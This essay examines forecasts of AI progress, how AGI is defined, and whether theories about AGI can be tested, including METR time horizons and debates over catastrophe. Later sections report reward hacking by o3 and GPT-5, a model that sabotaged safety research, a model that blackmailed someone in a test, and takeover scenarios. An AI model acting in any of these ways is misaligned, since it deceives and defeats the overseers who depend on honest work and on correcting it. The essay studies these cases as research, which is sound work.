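Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. *Superforecasters* earned that name by doing exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions about politics and current events, but few of them specialise in AI.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 80 superforecasters and 89 experts into the four-month Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants had incentives to forecast accurately and to give explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster expected an advanced AI system, as defined by four tests, in 2060, and the median expert expected it in 2046. The samples were small: about 33 superforecasters and 24 experts answered this question, and only nine of those experts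 specialised in AI.

The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other subject in the tournament. Notes from one team suggest why forecasters differed. Some extrapolated from the impressive models of the previous year or two, while others pointed to some 75 years of optimistic predictions, many of which had overlooked the difficulties. Both approaches are sensible. The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the launch of ChatGPT, which gave forecasters who extrapolated from recent models much more progress to consider.

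The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks experts, superforecasters and the public to answer questions about AI. Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, scored its forecasts and others in October 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most over the previous 18 months. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks a forecaster would have done pretty well by taking what company leaders expected in six months and predicting that it would take six to 18 months.

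The table gives some of the forecasts he discusses, with medians from two of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP surveys, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
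| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | For the end of 2026, experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5; public: 3 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
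| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress: $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Solution to an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers in late 2024: about 2054; Todd: 7% chance by the end of 2027 | September 2026 |

The largest error was in mathematics, where a solution came about 28 years earlier than AI researchers expected. In programming, AI passed the median expert's forecast for 2030 five years early. The forecasts of task length were out of date almost immediately. The record was 1.5 hours when that survey opened on 20 April, and METR published results for a much stronger model before the survey closed.

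Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether it would stay fast or return to its earlier pace, so he often guessed halfway between. He also made the mistake of expecting scores to rise by a fixed number of points. If a model goes from 2% to 4% in six months, adding another two points gives a forecast of 6%. If the score keeps doubling instead, it will reach 8% and then 16%, until few unsolved questions remain.

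Some forecasts may have been too high. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies' total revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he now thinks may be too high. He estimates that overall progress is 70–90% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario, although the scenario's revenue figures were too low.

His ranking is informative but rough, because the groups did not all answer the same questions, and an executive's "soon" is hard to compare with a forecaster's percentage and date. Superforecasters also do not always expect slower progress than the other groups. In the spring 2026 survey, they expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2037.

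### Does a good record carry over to AGI?

Someone who always predicts fast progress will look wise when progress is fast and foolish when it is slow. Most of the failed predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected date from before the "AI winter" of the 1980s and 1990s, when progress and funding fell short of people's hopes.

The questions in the table are also not independent, because one improvement in training can raise scores in both mathematics and programming and bring in customers. A forecaster who got five of the questions right may have made only one good guess about the pace of progress.

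A good record of predicting benchmark scores a year ahead gives little help in choosing between predicted dates for AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasters who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. The latter were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

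Todd had expected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new mathematical insights, but that gap turned out to be small. He and most other forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, which he counts as correct. So many of the same people underestimated what AI could do but were right about how little it would change the economy. Their record is a reason to expect AGI sooner than they say if AGI means a certain level of reasoning, but the record is much less clear if AGI means doing most of the economy's work.

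The largest disagreements are about events that have not happened yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that asked whether AI could soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median specialist in AI forecasting put the chance at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 8%. Accurate forecasts of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue would not show which group's estimate to believe.

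Superforecasters proved their skill over much shorter periods. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away. That is impressive, but a forecast for 2060 looks decades further ahead. AI systems can now match superforecasters, and one won a leading forecasting contest in September 2026, but they showed this skill on similarly short-term questions.

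### Who decides that AGI has arrived?

Forecasters are often graded by the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the most optimistic quarter of LEAP's experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, and the least optimistic quarter gave 30%. AI produced a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, so a forecast of 81% scores (1 − 0.81)², or about 0.04, and one of 30% scores 0.49. An uninformed guess of 50% would have scored 0.25.

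People can't score a forecast about AGI until they agree on whether AGI has arrived. Suppose that in 2020 someone gave a 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2026. The forecast's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.01 if AGI has not arrived by then and 0.81 if it has. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

Experts disagree about when AGI will arrive even when they are given the same definition. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. Of the researchers, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% thought nobody could build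 it. The definition doesn't specify how wide the range of tasks must be, so researchers who agree about every fact could still give different answers.

Forecasting organisations therefore write *resolution criteria*, which are rules for deciding how a question comes out. Some use a list of tests. For the 2060 and 2046 forecasts in the 2022 tournament, a single AI system had to:

1. Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with interrogators trying to catch it out.
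2. Answer questions well across many fields.
3. Do well on programming problems like those in job interviews.
4. Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play.

These are much easier to check than "every task", but they leave out most of what people care about. A system could pass all four and be unable to run a project for a month. 80,000 Hours makes a similar complaint about the AGI question on Metaculus, a website that combines the forecasts of hundreds of people. That question requires skill with robots, so an AI that could do any office job might fail. An AI that could do hardly any office job might also pass, because the question doesn't require long projects or scientific insight.

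Readers can also lose track of which criterion a date belongs to. 80,000 Hours lists the Metaculus forecast and the tournament's as using the same definition, although Metaculus's involves a robot and the tournament's four tests don't. The tournament's superforecasters gave a much later date than Metaculus users did, even though the tournament's test was easier in at least that respect.

Another approach is to let a person decide whether AGI exists, as in the tournament's question on when Nick Bostrom would affirm that it does. A human judge can consider abilities that nobody thought to list, but forecasters then have to predict the judge as well as the technology. Superforecasters gave a 74.8% chance that Bostrom would have affirmed it by 2100. He would be 127 by then, so they were presumably forecasting AGI without considering whether he would be alive to judge it.

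A panel avoids relying on one person, but its forecasts can be misread. LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked experts to predict what share of the panel would say the rapid one fitted best. The average answer was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute at first mistakenly reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. An expert who was certain that a quarter of the panel would choose the rapid scenario should answer 25%, even if she thought there was no chance of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording after a reader objected, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

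How AGI is defined can affect forecasts more than decades of extra time. In the tournament, superforecasters gave about a 21% chance that by 2050 Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. In a survey shortly afterwards, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound change. More superforecasters answered the second question, and they weren't rewarded for accuracy, but the stricter definition probably explains much of the drop.

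Better criteria would not remove all disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

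## Can a theory of AGI be tested before AGI exists?

People can check a forecast of a benchmark score within a year or two, but theories about AGI itself are harder to check. There are at least three kinds. Some are about what AGI requires, such as Yann LeCun's view that it needs a world model. Some are about when it will arrive. Others are about how it will behave, such as Muehlhauser's view that a capable system will protect its final goals. A person can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another, for example by correctly predicting that AGI will seek power but getting the date wrong by thirty years.

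Researchers can test theories of AGI directly if today's systems already count as AGI. Otherwise, they have to test the theories on systems that fall short of AGI, then decide how far the results apply to it.

### Predictions that can fail

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory must be *falsifiable*, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. Einstein's theory of gravity implied that the sun bends starlight twice as much as Newton's theory did, and astronomers tested this in 1919 by photographing stars near the sun during an eclipse. The photographs could have refuted Einstein's theory, but they supported it. Popper contrasted this with the psychology of Alfred Adler, which explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority and seemed to fit anything a person might do. Adler's theory could say that a man who pushes a child into a river needs to prove he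 dares to commit a crime, and that a man who jumps in to save the child needs to prove he dares to attempt the rescue.

A failed prediction doesn't always refute the theory behind it, because every prediction also relies on other assumptions. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics, and the philosopher W. V. Quine extended it to knowledge in general. In the 1840s Uranus was not following the orbit astronomers had calculated from Newton's laws. Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and dropped the assumption that astronomers knew of all the planets. He calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot. Mercury's orbit was slightly off too, so he proposed another planet, Vulcan, nearer the sun. Nobody found Vulcan, and this time Newton's theory was at fault.

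When a prediction fails, it is therefore reasonable to blame a side assumption rather than the theory, as long as other people can check the assumption that replaces it. Astronomers could check theirs by pointing a telescope at the right part of the sky. Someone whose prediction about AI fails may say that the benchmark was flawed or that the model had already seen the answers, but they should also say how to check that.

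### Learning about black holes from water

Physicists who study black holes also have to test a theory without access to its subject. In 1974 Stephen Hawking predicted that black holes give off faint radiation, but the radiation from one as heavy as the sun would be far too weak to detect. Physicists can instead experiment on an *analogue system*, one they study to learn about another they can't reach. When water flows faster than waves can travel through it, the waves can't get upstream, much as light can't get out of a black hole, and similar equations describe both. *Analogue gravity and its scientific confirmatory role* (Shahbazi, 2023) cites experiments that detected an analogue of Hawking's radiation in a water tank in 2011 and in an ultracold gas in 2016.

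The philosophers Radin Dardashti, Karim Thébault and Eric Winsberg argued in 2017 that such experiments could help confirm Hawking's prediction for real black holes. According to *What is so special about analogue simulations?* (2022), they think the support can be much stronger than that from an ordinary analogy, but only with independent evidence that the radiation does not depend on small-scale physics. That evidence is hard to get, because water consists of molecules and nobody knows what space is like at the smallest scales. *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (2018) objects that the argument begs the question. An experiment on water supports a claim about black holes only if the two are alike in the relevant way, and nobody can check that without a black hole.

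Today's AI systems can serve as analogues of a future AGI, as water tanks do for black holes in physics. The AI analogue may be closer to its target, because engineers may well build AGI by improving today's systems. But physicists have equations for both the tank and the black hole, while AI researchers have none that connect a present model to AGI and don't know which development path will lead there.

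An example shows the effect of this uncertainty. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a theory is true, and the theory is that AGI will cheat to get reward whenever it can. She finds that present systems cheat in a new test. If AGI will share the mechanism behind this, the finding has a probability of 0.8 if the theory is true and 0.2 if it is false. That ratio of four to one should raise her confidence in the theory from 50% to 80%.

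Now suppose there is only a 60% chance that AGI will share the mechanism. If it won't, the finding has no bearing on the theory, and its probability is 0.3 either way. Averaging over the two possibilities gives

P(finding, if the theory is true) = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60

P(finding, if the theory is false) = 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.24

The finding is now only 2.5 times more likely if the theory is true than if it is false, so her confidence in the theory should rise to 71%. If the chance of a shared mechanism were 10%, her confidence should rise to only 55%. These numbers are invented, but evidence from weaker systems works this way. Doubts about whether the mechanism is shared make the evidence weaker but not worthless, so a study of whether the mechanism carries over can be as useful as another example of cheating.

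### Things language models would never do

In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a language model would never learn that when you push a table, an object on it moves too. He thought this was so obvious that no text explained it, so even a vastly more powerful model would not learn it from text. By 2023 ChatGPT could correctly say what happens to the object.

LeCun's prediction rested on the theory that language models cannot work out physical facts that nobody has written down, and on the assumption that nobody had written this one down. He could keep the theory by dropping the assumption, because somebody may have described a moving table online, and many people certainly did after the podcast. Researchers can check for this by inventing odder situations, such as a jug on a tray on a trolley that hits a kerb, since a model that gets hundreds of these right has not simply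 read the answers.

He could also say that the model can describe the physical world but can't act in it, and today's models do struggle with physical tasks such as laundry. But that is different from his original claim, which was that the model would never learn the fact.

His broader theory, that AGI needs a world model, could still be true either way, because language models may have learned a rough world model from text. But if they have, the theory no longer implies that they will fall short of AGI. Only an AGI without a world model could refute the theory outright. To recognise one, researchers would need to be able to detect a world model without relying on how well the system performed.

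Gary Marcus has similarly defended his theory that AGI needs symbolic reasoning as well as neural networks. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he responds to a graph in which the best models could do software tasks that take people up to 16 hours. He attributes much of the recent progress to symbolic tools, such as programs that run and check a model's code, and says this vindicates hybrid systems. He adds that his essay "Deep learning is hitting a wall" was about the limits of pure scaling.

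This explanation could well be right, and researchers can test it by giving the same model the same tasks with and without the tools. The software around a model can clearly matter, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed, although that software preserved the model's memory and did not reason with symbols. Marcus's explanation becomes hard to refute only if every model that can run a program counts as a hybrid, because nearly every commercial system would then be one. His bet with Miles Brundage tests his judgment better because it names ten tasks and a date.

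### What the seven-month trend predicted

Timing theories are the easiest to test if they predict something measurable along the way. The best-known measurements are METR's time horizons. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. One of the shortest, at about three seconds, was to pick out the right kind of file from a list of four. One of the longest, at eight hours, was to rewrite a program that tests trading strategies so that it ran 30 times faster. They then gave the tasks to 13 AI models and fitted a curve to each model's results:

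P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, and β measures how steeply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. The model's *time horizon*, h, is the value of t at which the formula gives a 50% chance of success. The horizon for 80% success was about a fifth as long.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Anyone who expected this trend to continue had to predict that the horizon would double about 2.9 times over the next 20 months, reaching just over seven hours by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at up to 27 hours, nearly four times as long.

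But METR's November update changed the tasks, adding much longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such changes can shift the estimate for a model even when the model stays the same. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by more than half. A defender of the seven-month trend could therefore attribute some of the gap to the change in tasks.

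They probably account for only part of it, because horizons were already growing faster on the original tasks. The table shows the horizon that each of METR's trends would imply for November 2026, starting from one hour in March 2025.

| Trend | Doubling time | Implied horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, as first published | 7 months | 7 hours |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 13 hours |
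| Since 2023, revised tasks | 131 days | 25 hours |
| Since 2024, original tasks | 109 days | 48 hours |
| Since 2024, revised tasks | 89 days | 116 hours |

All five assume exponential growth, but their predictions range from one working day to about three working weeks. One of them was bound to be close, and METR calculated the lower four using data from after March 2025, so the match with 25 hours is not a successful forecast. The claim that horizons will keep doubling is hard to refute unless the forecaster also says how quickly they will double.

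In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of between 15 and 40 hours. By early March METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of the tasks were still hard enough to separate the best models. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already seemed much too low. The November figure turned out to be quite close to the forecast.

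Other researchers have checked METR's measurements. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, though it is often an average of a few attempts or an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for this changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizons kept doubling after models passed this easy stretch, so their underlying ability may have grown faster than the graph shows.

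A more basic objection is that the tasks are unlike real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that a computer scores them all, none involves working with or against anyone else, and mistakes have consequences in only a few. He also thinks METR's sample of people was biased and too small. Kwa and colleagues had acknowledged that the tasks differ from real work. They found that models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but had improved at a similar pace on both.

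Data from inside AI companies now provide a separate check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. This implies a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure. Much of that gap could come from whose work is timed. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers on some of METR's own programming tasks. A task that takes a contractor 27 hours might therefore take a maintainer between 1.5 and 5.4 hours.

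The difference is larger at 80% success. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI succeeds this often on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and that benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long. Jaggedness may explain some of the difference. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models, so they can still fail at some kinds of short tasks.

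None of this gives a date for AGI. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* makes this objection to people who read METR's first graph as a forecast of AGI within five years. To get a date, a forecaster has to assume how long the horizon must be, and also that skill at software comes with the other abilities AGI needs. The second assumption looks doubtful, because Newsroom America reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of them useful.

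The original forecast for month-long tasks will be easier to judge. Kwa and colleagues calculated that if the trend continued, models would reach a horizon of 167 working hours, about a month, between late 2028 and early 2031. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes about 2.6 doublings. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the pace METR reported in November 2026, that would happen around September 2027. If it does and nobody thinks the result is AGI, anyone who had named a month as the threshold will have been wrong, but people who hadn't named one can still pick a longer horizon.

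### Agents that seize their reward

Theories of behaviour sometimes come with proofs. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied agents closely based on AIXI that could use a "delusion box", a device that replaces what an agent observes with whatever the agent chooses. They compared four kinds of agent, which try to get reward, reach a goal, predict what they will observe, or gain knowledge.

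The reward-seeking agent uses the box because it cares only about the size of the reward it receives, not whether the reward comes from doing its job. Suppose it can earn 0.7 a round by doing its job, or spend 50 rounds without reward setting up the box, which then shows it a reward of 1 every round. Over 1,000 rounds, the job yields 700 and the box 950. The predictor also gains from the box, because it can use it to make its observations perfectly predictable. The knowledge-seeker does not use it, because it would learn nothing from observations it had chosen itself.

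Muehlhauser and Hibbard compare the reward-seeker to rats in the 1950s that pressed a lever to stimulate the reward circuits in their own brains, even when this meant not eating. The proof came more than a decade before anyone gave language models long programming tasks and a score to maximise.

Models trained to get high scores do now cheat. In June 2025 METR reported that o3, an OpenAI model, had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks. When METR asked it to write a faster program, for example, o3 searched the grading software for the correct answer, which the grader had already calculated, and handed that in. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, getting a high score without doing what the designers wanted. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) also describes many cases of cheating by GPT-5, and METR revised its tasks in January 2026 partly because some were easy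 to hack.

This resembles what Ring and Orseau predicted, and it is evidence against the view that a well-trained model will do only what its designers meant. But these models differ from the agent in the proof. That agent takes over the channel that delivers its reward, whereas most of these models exploited a badly designed test. The agent also uses the box whenever doing so increases its reward, while o3 did not cheat in most of its attempts. It cheated in less than 1% of attempts at METR's more ordinary tasks, where it usually couldn't see how the scoring worked.

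The largest difference is that the agent in the proof seeks reward by definition. Training with reward strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, which need not make a model seek reward. If that behaviour included tampering with tests, the model may tamper out of habit. Reward-seeking and habit would both lead models to cheat, so a new case of cheating barely helps to choose between the two explanations. A better experiment would offer a model a way to raise its score that was unlike anything it had practised. A reward-seeking model should take it, while a model acting out of habit should mostly miss it.

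Some findings fit neither explanation well. In November 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported that a model which had learned to cheat on programming exercises also began to sabotage research on AI safety, though no one had rewarded it for doing so. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared. The reward for cheating was the same in both cases, so the instruction apparently changed what the model learned about the kind of character it was playing. An agent like AIXI has no character to learn about, so Ring and Orseau's proof is of little use for this part of a language model's behaviour.

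### Are theories of catastrophe unfalsifiable?

The hardest theory to test is that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI defend it in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training gives AI systems strange motives that nobody intended, and that a system much more powerful than people would kill them as a side effect of acting on those motives.

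Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that this is closer to theology than science. They run Mechanize, a company that wants AI to automate work, so they have an interest in the answer. They ask for a theory that makes predictions about systems that come before superintelligence, rather than for a superintelligence as evidence. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or how easily developers would get them to behave well, then declared the theory compatible with both.

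Yudkowsky and Soares do cite present systems, including a model that blackmailed someone in a test, models that cheated on programming tasks, and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". They say this is what one would expect of AI with "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are human behaviours, and fit a theory that models pick up human drives from human writing. This is a strong reply, because if both theories predict such behaviour, the examples cannot favour the alien one. But the examples still count against the idea that training reliably produces the motives developers want, and human motives in a very powerful machine would also be some cause for concern.

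Barnett and colleagues also point out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. They think the theory would "most naturally predict" that people would catch it doing so. This argument fits badly with their essay's title, which calls the theory unfalsifiable, because evidence can't count against an unfalsifiable theory. In *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, a reader who signs as S.K. disputes the prediction, arguing that an AI would be unlikely to attempt a takeover unless it knew it could succeed. Another reader, responding to a copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected to accepting only empirical evidence. Theoretical arguments do carry some weight, as the rocket equation did, but that equation rested on laws that experiments had already confirmed.

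The claim that superintelligence would kill everyone is falsifiable in principle, since people could build one and survive. But nobody can safely run that test, and the same is true of the claim that superintelligence will be fine. Two people may agree about everything AI will do over the next five years and disagree only about what happens once it is strong enough to defeat humanity. Until then, no observation can show which of them is right, which is a problem for both views equally. A claim that is hard to test may still be true, but great confidence in it is suspect.

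Yudkowsky and Soares think the difficulty of testing is built into the problem. They argue that before a certain point, AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and that after it, any attempt to do either would succeed. Engineers can test their safety ideas only before this point, but the ideas have to work after it, "on the first try". If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, Wang's view that people will learn from working systems how to make AI safe is dangerous, because a mistake after this point could kill everyone.

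Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is such a sharp division. They compare future AI to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. They argue that AI will pass through many such stages, and that people can notice and correct problems at each one, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. This is a good argument that the final step may be small, but it doesn't show that the step is harmless. A system that behaved well only because it expected a takeover attempt to fail would give no warning at earlier stages. How worrying that is depends on whether training tends to produce such systems. Researchers can study this now by giving models what looks like a real chance to misbehave undetected, though the models may recognise the test.

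If weak systems are a poor guide to strong ones, both reassuring and alarming evidence from them should count for less. In the earlier example, finding that models cheated raised the probability of the theory from 50% to 71%, instead of 80%, because we were only 60% confident that AGI would share the mechanism. If the same test had found no cheating, the probability would have fallen to about 34%, instead of the 20% we would reach if we were certain the mechanism was shared. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore can't use the gap between weak and strong systems to dismiss friendly chatbots and then treat the blackmail as full-strength evidence. Mechanize also can't treat well-behaved models as strong evidence of safety while dismissing misbehaviour as something that developers will fix.

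Yudkowsky and Soares have a better reason, unrelated to the gap, to treat friendly and hostile answers differently. Developers train chatbots to sound friendly, so a chatbot will sound friendly whatever its motives. Suppose a model with good motives gives a friendly answer 99% of the time, and a model that has merely learned to seem nice does so 95% of the time. One friendly answer then hardly favours either explanation, but the second model is five times as likely as the first to give a hostile answer.

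Small amounts of evidence add up, however. On those figures, about 40 friendly answers would cancel out one hostile one, and people have had billions of conversations with AI. Barnett and colleagues could fairly say that this is a lot of evidence to ignore. But the answers add up this way only if they are independent, and nearly all of these conversations tested the same thing, which is how a model behaves when it has little to gain by behaving badly.
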